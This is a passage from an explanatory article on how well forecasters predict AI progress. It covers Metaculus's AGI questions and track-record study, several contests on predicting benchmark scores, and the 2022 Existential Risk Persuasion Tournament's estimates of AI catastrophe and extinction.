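It is harder to explain why the general AI date rose by three years during 2025 and then fell by nearly as much. About 300 more people had joined the question by the autumn, so some of the rise may have come from newcomers rather than from people changing their minds. Metaculus lets users post "key factors" on a question and vote on them, but these do little to explain the changes. In late October 2025 the leading factors on Anthony's weakly general question included a Chinese war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, with 22. Delays in connecting data centres to the electricity grid, a more serious suggestion, had no votes.

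The forecasts behind these dates are also very uncertain. In early 2025, when the median date for general AI was April 2030, the middle half of the probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038. Forecasters gave a 1.7% chance that no such system would appear before 2200. By mid-2026, the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

In July 2023, the median forecast for the weakly general AI question was January 2026, but that date passed without the question resolving. Slow AI progress was not the reason. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most groups of forecasters had expected less progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Forecasters can therefore underestimate AI progress in general and still expect AI to pass a particular list of tests too early. A single miss is also weak evidence about their skill, since even a perfectly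 calibrated median will be too early half the time.

A more recent figure is doubtful. On 4 September 2026, a reader commented on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, that Metaculus's AGI median was February 2033 that day. But Metaculus's list from mid-2026 gave 8 November 2030 for general AI and 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI. The median could have risen by more than two years over the summer, as it did during 2025. February 2033 is also close to the figure from the previous winter, however, so the reader may have used an old number.

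### What people think they are forecasting

Forecasters may not be answering the questions as written. Someone who sees the words "general AI" may enter a date for their own idea of AGI without considering the question's criteria, such as assembling a model car, and Metaculus cannot tell from the date which definition they used.

Some of the site's other forecasts suggest that this happens. In mid-2026, Metaculus's median forecast for the gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence. Even so, it would be strange for superintelligent AI to arrive before an AI that meets the general AI question's requirements, which include assembling a plastic model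 Ferrari.

The median forecast was that 39.7% of the US population would have a job five years after AGI, compared with about 60% in recent years. Only 28 people had answered, but they too seem to have had in mind an AI that can replace a large part of the workforce, which is much more than the four tests require.

### Metaculus's study of its own record

Metaculus's AGI questions can't be scored until they resolve, but many of its shorter-term questions about AI have already resolved. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, May 2023), by Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, reports the site's results on these. It was partly a reply to a claim that the site's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI were "near chance".

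The researchers took every resolved question in four AI categories. The 64 yes-or-no questions had 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and the 88 questions with a number or date as the answer had 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users. They used the Brier score for the yes-or-no questions and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for the others. The CRPS treats a numeric forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the answer will be below each possible value, and averages their Brier scores. Lower scores are better on both.

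| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numeric and date questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecast with no information | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction is a second way of combining forecasts, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards the extremes. A forecaster with no information would give 50% on every yes-or-no question and spread probability evenly over the whole range of a numeric one. The Community Prediction's error was 17% lower than this forecaster's on yes-or-no questions and 44% lower on the others.

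Metaculus estimated a less than 0.1% chance that luck alone explained the advantage on numeric and date questions. Its case on yes-or-no questions was weaker. The critics' score of 0.237 came from a small subset of the questions, and the full set's score of 0.207 is clearly better. Metaculus also noted that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0.21 on events with a true probability of 30%, so a mediocre score can simply mean that the questions were hard. When the researchers simulated outcomes assuming that the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207.

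The simulation is consistent with the forecasts being well calibrated, but 64 questions are too few to rule out that they were somewhat miscalibrated. It also doesn't show that the forecasts were useful, which takes more than good calibration. Beating a forecast of 50% on every question is also easy if most of the developments that people ask about never happen.

Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder than most, but the study gives no scores for other subjects to compare. Its AI categories cover much more than AI capabilities, including research funding, export bans and the popularity of academic fields. Metaculus acknowledges that a good record across all these questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular question, such as the date of AGI.

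In the discussion under the study, one of its authors said the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the numeric AI questions where it did worst, and that pushing it towards the extremes increased the overconfidence. A reader noted that Metaculus had an obvious conflict of interest in evaluating its own forecasts and asked for the data. The author replied that the forecasts were available through the site's public API and offered to share the code.

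### An outside analysis and the overdue questions

Metaculus recommends an earlier analysis by the forecaster Charles Dillon as a complement to its own. Dillon, then a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, studied whether Metaculus users expected too much or too little progress in AI. He collected 259 AI questions and took the Community Prediction a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, before the answer could become obvious.

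Dillon found 41 resolved yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a certain date. The forecasts implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of so few happening would be only 2.5%. But a general slowdown in AI would affect many of them at once, so he called this weak evidence that users overestimated the speed of progress.

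The crowd's Brier score on these questions was 0.203, where lower is better. A person who said 27% every time, the share of developments that happened, would have scored 0.196. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but a crowd that was good at telling likely developments from unlikely ones should have scored lower than 0.196.

Forecasts on numeric questions were overconfident but not clearly biased in either direction. Of 16 results, eight pointed to faster or less safe progress than forecasters expected, and eight to slower or safer progress. Only two fell inside the forecast range that should have contained half of them.

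Questions about dates are harder to judge because those whose events happen early resolve first. Six of the seven that had resolved did so sooner than expected, which could make forecasters look too cautious. Dillon therefore also looked at the questions still open. Forecasters had given five events at least a 75% chance of having happened by the time of his analysis, and only two had.

Many questions in his collection were overdue, meaning that the answer should have been known but nobody had entered it. The person who wrote many of them told Dillon that he would settle up to 40 within a few weeks, but eighteen months later he had not. That is a lot compared with the 152 questions in Metaculus's own study, and the missing ones may not be typical. When a predicted breakthrough happens, people notice and ask for the question to be resolved, but when it doesn't, someone has to remember to close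 the question. The overdue questions may therefore include a larger share of breakthroughs that didn't happen than the resolved ones, in which case a complete record would make the forecasters look even more prone to expect breakthroughs too early.

Metaculus said in 2023 that it planned further analyses, and it last edited the study in March 2024. Its track record page lets anyone filter the scores for AI questions, but that does not solve the problem of overdue questions. Todd's comparison of superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders is the most relevant later evidence about forecasters in general. In that comparison, forecasters usually expected too little progress. Moving every AI forecast later after reading Dillon would have made that mistake worse.

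### Volunteers and distant deadlines

Metaculus does not choose who answers its questions. 80,000 Hours suspects that the site's AGI forecasters are unusually interested in AI, and people with that interest are likely to expect more from it. The Community Prediction may strengthen this effect because it gives more weight to recent forecasts. A sceptic who entered 2080 in 2021 and then lost interest now has very little influence compared with an enthusiast who updates every month.

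Forecasters who did not choose the subject gave later dates. In 2022 researchers asked 33 superforecasters about AGI under the same definition, and their median answer was a 25% chance by 2048. In February 2026 Metaculus users gave the same chance by 2029. But ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from who was answering. Interest in AI may also make forecasts more accurate. Todd found that AI experts, who are not a neutral sample either, had underestimated the pace of progress but had still forecast it better than superforecasters.

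Metaculus can reduce the influence of weak forecasters through the Metaculus Prediction, which takes past accuracy into account. It scored better than the ordinary Community Prediction on yes-or-no questions about AI, but slightly worse on numeric and date questions, which include the AGI forecasts.

The other difficulty is that forecasters lose no points for a bad AGI forecast until the question resolves, and both questions can stay open until the end of 2199. Metaculus's scores cover the whole time a question is open, so a poor forecast from 2026 will eventually count against the forecaster. But while someone who expects AGI too late will lose points as soon as it arrives, someone who expects it too early can be wrong for decades before being scored, and will never be scored if AGI does not come. On the question of whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI, which stood at 1% in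 mid-2026, forecasters could never receive points for a correct "yes" because no one would be alive to award them.

Metaculus's best answer is that its users also forecast many AI questions with closer deadlines, so mistakes show up sooner. It calls this wider record the best option available for now. But half of the yes-or-no questions that Dillon scored lasted 77 days or less, while in mid-2026 the median forecast date for general AI was more than four years away.

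## Contests to predict AI benchmark scores, from 2021 to 2026

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which developers compare AI systems. Forecasters can learn within a year whether they predicted a benchmark score correctly, but they may wait decades to learn whether they were right about AGI. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, to run a contest on predicting benchmark scores.

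### The Hypermind contest

Between August and the end of September 2021, entrants predicted the best score that any AI system would achieve on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's own group had released, consists of competition mathematics problems. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, from high school to professional level. The other two tested whether systems could recognise what happens in a video and whether they could classify images altered to fool them.

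Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes spread over the four years, with more money for the later dates. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) counted 60 to 70 participants, who earned about $20 per question on average. But the contest's 2022 ranking listed 146 names, according to *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, whose author finished 70th despite missing badly on two questions.

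Forecasters entered a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely they thought each score was. This let Steinhardt check both their central estimate and their 90% interval, the range that should contain the result nine times out of ten.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
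| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Altered images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the crowd's 90% intervals, and the other two were within them. On MATH, where the best score in 2021 was 6.9%, the crowd had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt had thought these forecasts were too optimistic, but the best score nearly reached 52% in the first year.

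The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model whose results appeared on the day of the deadline. If Google had published a day later, the best score on record would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The apparent accuracy of a forecast for a single year can therefore depend heavily on when a company publishes. Here, though, a delay would only have moved the crowd's error into the following year.

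Hypermind's software limited how wide a curve forecasters could draw, which may have made them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland of Samotsvety, who took part, said he had not used the full width allowed on MATH, but would probably have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows. Even then, he thought there was a 90% chance that the result would have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, made with software that had neither restriction. The score AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast for 2026, so neither the software nor the low pay can fully explain why forecasters underestimated progress.

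A reader suggested that forecasters could have used how quickly scores on other benchmarks rose after publication as a base rate. On LAMBADA, a language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One example is not enough to establish a base rate, but it shows that such a jump had happened before.

Steinhardt concluded that the forecasters had done badly but better than he had, and probably better than the typical machine learning researcher. He had no advance predictions from researchers to check that last comparison. He also worried that progress had been slower than expected only on the altered images, which test a safety property, but a shortfall of 3.8 points on one benchmark is weak evidence of a wider pattern.

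### How the later years came out

By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared these results with forecasts from several groups, including his own from July 2022. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. Metaculus's Community Prediction did a little better.

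Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right this time but were far too low on MMLU again. Their median MMLU forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt pointed out publicly that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%. One reader asked whether some of their forecasts were left over from the previous year, which would make the comparison unfair.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from a separate 2022 tournament, with Hypermind last. The middle of this ranking is the least certain because that tournament had asked about 2024, so he judged its forecasts against Metaculus's newer ones rather than against results. Still, experts now looked better than generalists, the reverse of his impression a year earlier. He thought this was partly because the experts' earlier "forecasts" were hallway remarks,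 while they made the new ones formally, with a small reward for accuracy.

By the contest's last deadline in June 2025, the best models scored above 97% on MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark's problems. In 2021, the crowd had forecast 52%. The experts in the 2022 tournament had more information but gave only a 21.4% chance to the MATH score that AI reached by June 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

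### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, ran a broader survey with the AI Futures Project. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Five questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, four were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models are, one was about revenue, and one was about public opinion.

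The respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them through social media, its mailing list and its own contacts. Half expected AI to do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such AI would be extremely bad for humanity.

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the results. The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome. This share should be about 80% if the respondents were well calibrated.

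| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
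| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

This crowd predicted benchmark scores much better than Hypermind's had in 2022. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, although only about a third of respondents gave intervals.

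The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right only because it combined two groups of forecasts that missed in opposite directions. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% by the company's own count. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem in spring 2026, when METR published a new result on a measure while a survey about it was still open.

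Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the best system finished seven points below the forecast of 88%. Some had reasonably argued that companies were training their models specifically to do well on the benchmark, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they rise from the bottom of the range. But Epoch AI found that all the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so a score of 88% would have required one system to do slightly better than all of them combined. *AI 2027* also forecast too high a score, predicting 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5% according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

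On Cybench, by contrast, the forecast was 20 points too low. Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. AI Digest had also told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%.

Revenue was the biggest surprise, growing almost fivefold. The starting figure AI Digest supplied was again too low, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But even someone who started there and expected revenue to triple, at the high end of what many respondents assumed, would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Public concern grew much less than respondents expected, perhaps because people who think about AI all day overestimate how much others think about it.

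Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to high. All three happened. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The weapons question accounts for most of that score, and without it the average would be 0.14. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare that question ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category.

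### The 2026 survey and one forecaster's predictions

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the subjects as benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (the help that AI gives its users). Most of the answers depend on where things stand on 31 December.

One question is what the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one number, will be in 2026. The highest score at the start of the year was 154. Traders on Manifold's copy of the question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026*, have given the highest probability, 29%, to a score between 170 and 175.

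Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the 2025 survey, although she overestimated almost every benchmark and predicted revenue of only $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new forecasts, including $110 billion in combined annualised revenue by December. She also predicted METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take humans. Her median forecast for a 50% success rate was 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours.

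Cotra abandoned that forecast within two months. METR estimated that a model released in February had a time horizon of about 12 hours. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she then raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. But METR had so few long tasks left that its 95% range for the February model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, doubted that her colleagues could create new tasks fast enough to keep measuring.

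Her January list also had ten practical tasks. She gave five of them about an 80% chance of being within AI's ability by the end of 2026, and the other five about 20%. In August she graded them on Planned Obsolescence:

| Area | Task given 80% | August verdict | Task given 20% | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
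| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film of festival standard, over ten minutes long | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text game or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Done "in spirit" |

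Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied that five of the ten tasks would be done by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they came at a steady pace. Four were done by then, counting the two doubtful successes, about 30% ahead of schedule. Without the mathematics paper, progress would have matched her forecast.

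She made that judgment herself. AI systems had proved new theorems, but several people told her the systems could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She counted the prediction as fulfilled in spirit because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made it. She also had help from two AI models, which gave different answers about the birthday party. Self-scoring like this is useful because it is public and she admits the doubtful cases, but a forecaster who both writes the questions and judges the answers has a lot of freedom.

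### What a benchmark score can settle

Benchmark questions leave less room for this kind of judgement and come up often enough for people to learn from their mistakes, but they still need detailed rules. Shortly after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code. Steinhardt saw nothing in the wording of Metaculus's question that excluded the result, while another commenter said the rules had banned calculators since early 2022, because code can solve some problems by trying every answer.

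Benchmarks can also change. The maintainers of OSWorld altered most of its tasks in July 2025, during the forecast period. The final RE-Bench score covered only five of the original seven problems. FrontierMath forecasters started from one organisation's measurements and were scored on another's, although Epoch AI's own best result for o3 was 18.7% and OpenAI had reported 24%.

A model that does well on one of the five benchmarks usually does well on the others, so they are also not independent tests of a forecaster. Someone who simply expected a good year for AI would have looked skilful on most of them.

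The larger limitation is that a high score may be weak evidence of what AI can do at work. RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. An AI could therefore beat the experts on RE-Bench without being able to replace them. In 2025, by contrast, people who forecast benchmark scores accurately greatly underestimated how fast revenue would grow.

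Benchmark forecasts also do not show whose AI timeline is right. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on benchmarks as those who expected it later. Some of the disagreement over timelines is about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, while Lifland expects it much sooner. Epoch AI attributes much of that gap to how far each trusts benchmarks as a guide to progress towards AGI, so they could predict the same scores for next year and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

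## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Contests on benchmark scores test forecasts of the next year's results, not views about AGI or an AI catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked the same people both short-term and long-term questions. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts for dates from 2024 to 2100, debated them in teams, and could revise them. The organisers wanted to see whether the two groups could persuade each other, and whether people who did well on the early questions held different views about the end of the century.

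### Who took part

In the summer of 2021 Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied for a grant to run the tournament. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which gives his estimates of existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that people often cited Ord's figures, but that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what many experts thought. By the time the organisers published their results in July 2023, they were working as FRI, and Karger was a research director there.

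They advertised for participants through Phil Tetlock's research team's *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* and through professional contacts. About 500 people applied. Two analysts judged from publications and work history who counted as an expert, and a third settled disagreements. The final group had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, climate change, nuclear war or existential risk in general. (Some of FRI's posts swap the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so there must have been more than 80.)

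The experts were volunteers willing to spend months on the project, and Karger calls them a convenience sample. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader who quotes the full report in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). Since effective altruists tend to worry about AI, this probably raised the experts' risk estimates. But the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, which would have lowered the estimates. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

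### From private forecasts to mixed teams

Participants began by forecasting alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate teams to discuss the questions and revise their answers. Next they combined these into mixed teams, so that each group had to deal with the other's arguments. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

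Every participant answered the questions about existential risk. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as AI progress and the spread of democracy, and could answer more. The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered harms ranging from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

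### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Shortly before the tournament, its organisers argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that indicate how the distant ones will turn out.

The organizers could still pay for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, so they set aside part of the grant for bonuses in those years, calculated with a proper scoring rule. To reward persuasion, they had teammates vote on whose comments and explanations were most useful and gave the winners cash prizes.

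Neither method works for a question about extinction by 2100. If humanity survives, a person who gave extinction a 3% chance gets a Brier score of 0.03² = 0.0009, and one who said 0.38% gets 0.000014. The difference is too small to motivate forecasters, who would also have to wait 78 years for the money. Survival would also be weak evidence of which forecaster was right. The first gave it a probability of 97% and the second 99.62%, so it would favour the second by a factor of only 1.03.

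The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what others will forecast. Participants estimated the superforecasters' and the experts' answers, and earned more the closer they came. In theory, someone guessing the views of well-informed, careful people will think about the evidence those people would consider. The choice of group matters because a person paid to predict what a random passer-by in New York thinks about a complicated subject might just say 50%.

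Karger and his colleagues had tested the method on three groups of 500 members of the public. The first group was not paid for accuracy, the second was paid for being close to the truth, and the third was paid for being close to a panel of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. But the experiment used short-run questions, on which superforecasters were already known to be good, and nobody knows whether their forecasts about extinction are worth imitating.

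The organisers also asked participants for their own beliefs about the long-run risks, without paying them for accuracy. FRI's main results use these answers, so its description of its long-run forecasts as "incentivized" is only loosely true.

Participants who did well at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts (only five people), according to FRI's post on AI risk, written with the researcher Rose Hadshar. Both figures are far below the medians for the full groups. This may mean that people with better judgment worry less, but high scores may also have had other causes. The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom knew one another and had discussed forecasts for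 years. People who assume that others think as they do will also score well if their own view is close to the majority's.

### The forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction

These are the median forecasts at the end of the tournament. The expert figures come only from the AI experts, about 30 people.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
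| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 almost six times as high as the superforecasters did, and the probability of extinction by 2100 eight times as high. The ratio was largest for extinction by 2030, at 200 to 1, although both groups thought extinction by then extremely unlikely. These ratios matter to a government weighing costs against benefits, because eight times the probability justifies eight times the spending on the same proportional reduction in risk.

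The experts and superforecasters largely agreed on subjects where they could use past data. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that they also made similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. The experts were more pessimistic about things that have never happened, such as global nuclear war and an AI catastrophe, and the gap in percentage points was largest for AI.

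The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes combined, and the median expert gave 20% and 6%. People who gave high figures for AI usually also gave high figures for nuclear weapons and disease. That could reflect temperament, a considered belief that civilisation is fragile, or a belief that AI will make the other dangers worse.

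The two groups disagreed about AI's dangers but had similar priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes, the superforecasters gave slightly more to nuclear war than to AI in the final survey. Their median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4%, almost double their estimate for AI.

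These small percentages may depend heavily on how the organisers asked for them. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the two tournament groups. When FRI showed them the odds of some familiar rare events and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When it repeated the survey without the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest odds on the list, perhaps to mean "very unlikely".

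An FRI employee, speaking personally, expected the effect on the tournament's participants to be smaller, since most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but FRI had not tested for the effect in either group when Karger discussed the survey in 2024. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the superforecasters' figure by a factor of several hundred.

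### When they expected AGI

The main question about AGI was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written extensively on advanced AI, would affirm that it existed. Hadshar reports these medians:

| Group | Number of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AI experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

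Both groups thought AGI was more likely than not this century. A separate question about "advanced AI" used tests much like Metaculus's, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. The median date was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for AI experts, but only nine AI experts answered that question, and only five answered the question about Bostrom.

Medians from five people are unstable. On another question, the five AI experts who answered during the tournament gave a median 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100. In a survey just afterwards, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5%. The expert forecast of a 9% chance of AGI by 2030 could be just as unstable.

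In the same survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which is hard to reconcile with the 20.5% chance they had given earlier that Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050. They may have expected Bostrom to accept something less than the survey's definition, which was cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They may also have thought less carefully about the survey because it was unpaid. It would be odd if they had come to think AGI less likely, since ChatGPT came out just as the survey began.

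The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but that explains only part of their disagreement about extinction risk. In the survey, the organisers told participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070 and asked again about extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose to 1%, from 0.225% for the same people during the tournament. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' figure.

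### How little the debate changed

In their first private forecasts, the superforecasters gave a median 0.5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts gave 6%. By the end, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, or from a factor of 12 to a factor of 8. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the superforecasters' small drop moved them further from the experts' original forecast.

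The debate may not have persuaded even the experts. Karger says the narrowing is statistically significant if the forecasts are independent, which they were not, since teammates discussed them. News during those months may also have mattered. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much anyway, but he considers the dropout a serious problem for measuring persuasion.

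Too few people recorded both an early and a late forecast on the shorter-run questions for the organisers to measure any change, which Karger considers a design flaw. FRI followed up with a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts.

Some of the arguments were poor. Karger, who read them as they happened, recalls experts relying on Ord's book and superforecasters replying that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Other exchanges were excellent, and people conceded that they had overlooked something important. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, although he saw only a small part of the tournament. Many of the superforecasters he met thought recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of enthusiasm for AI. One doubted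 that AI could understand cause and effect, but McCluskey persuaded them to look at work on the problem.

McCluskey also thought that 59 questions were far too many, and that the teams should have concentrated on the few they disagreed on. Other participants blamed the format, in which teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people argued by writing comments on a website. One participant spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by the time they came. Karger now favours fewer questions and more structured discussions, but a smaller follow-up study with much longer discussions of AI risk also produced little agreement.

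Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. Over four months, people should move closer together if they update rationally on each other's evidence, but they may not if they mainly look for support for what they already think, especially if they can't be proved wrong until far in the future. As evidence, the researchers found that those most convinced of the risk from AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

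That pattern could also arise without bias. Someone who believes that AI will be harmless until it passes a certain level of ability, and very dangerous afterwards, would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The mistaken guesses about other people's views are harder to explain this way. The researchers' account also applies to both sides, since the superforecasters were no more willing to change their views.

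Outsiders also had to decide whether to defer. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and lowered it to 20–25% after reading the results. He said McCluskey's account of the sceptics' arguments had kept him from lowering it further, and noted that the participants had not deferred to one another either.

### The AI results up to 2025

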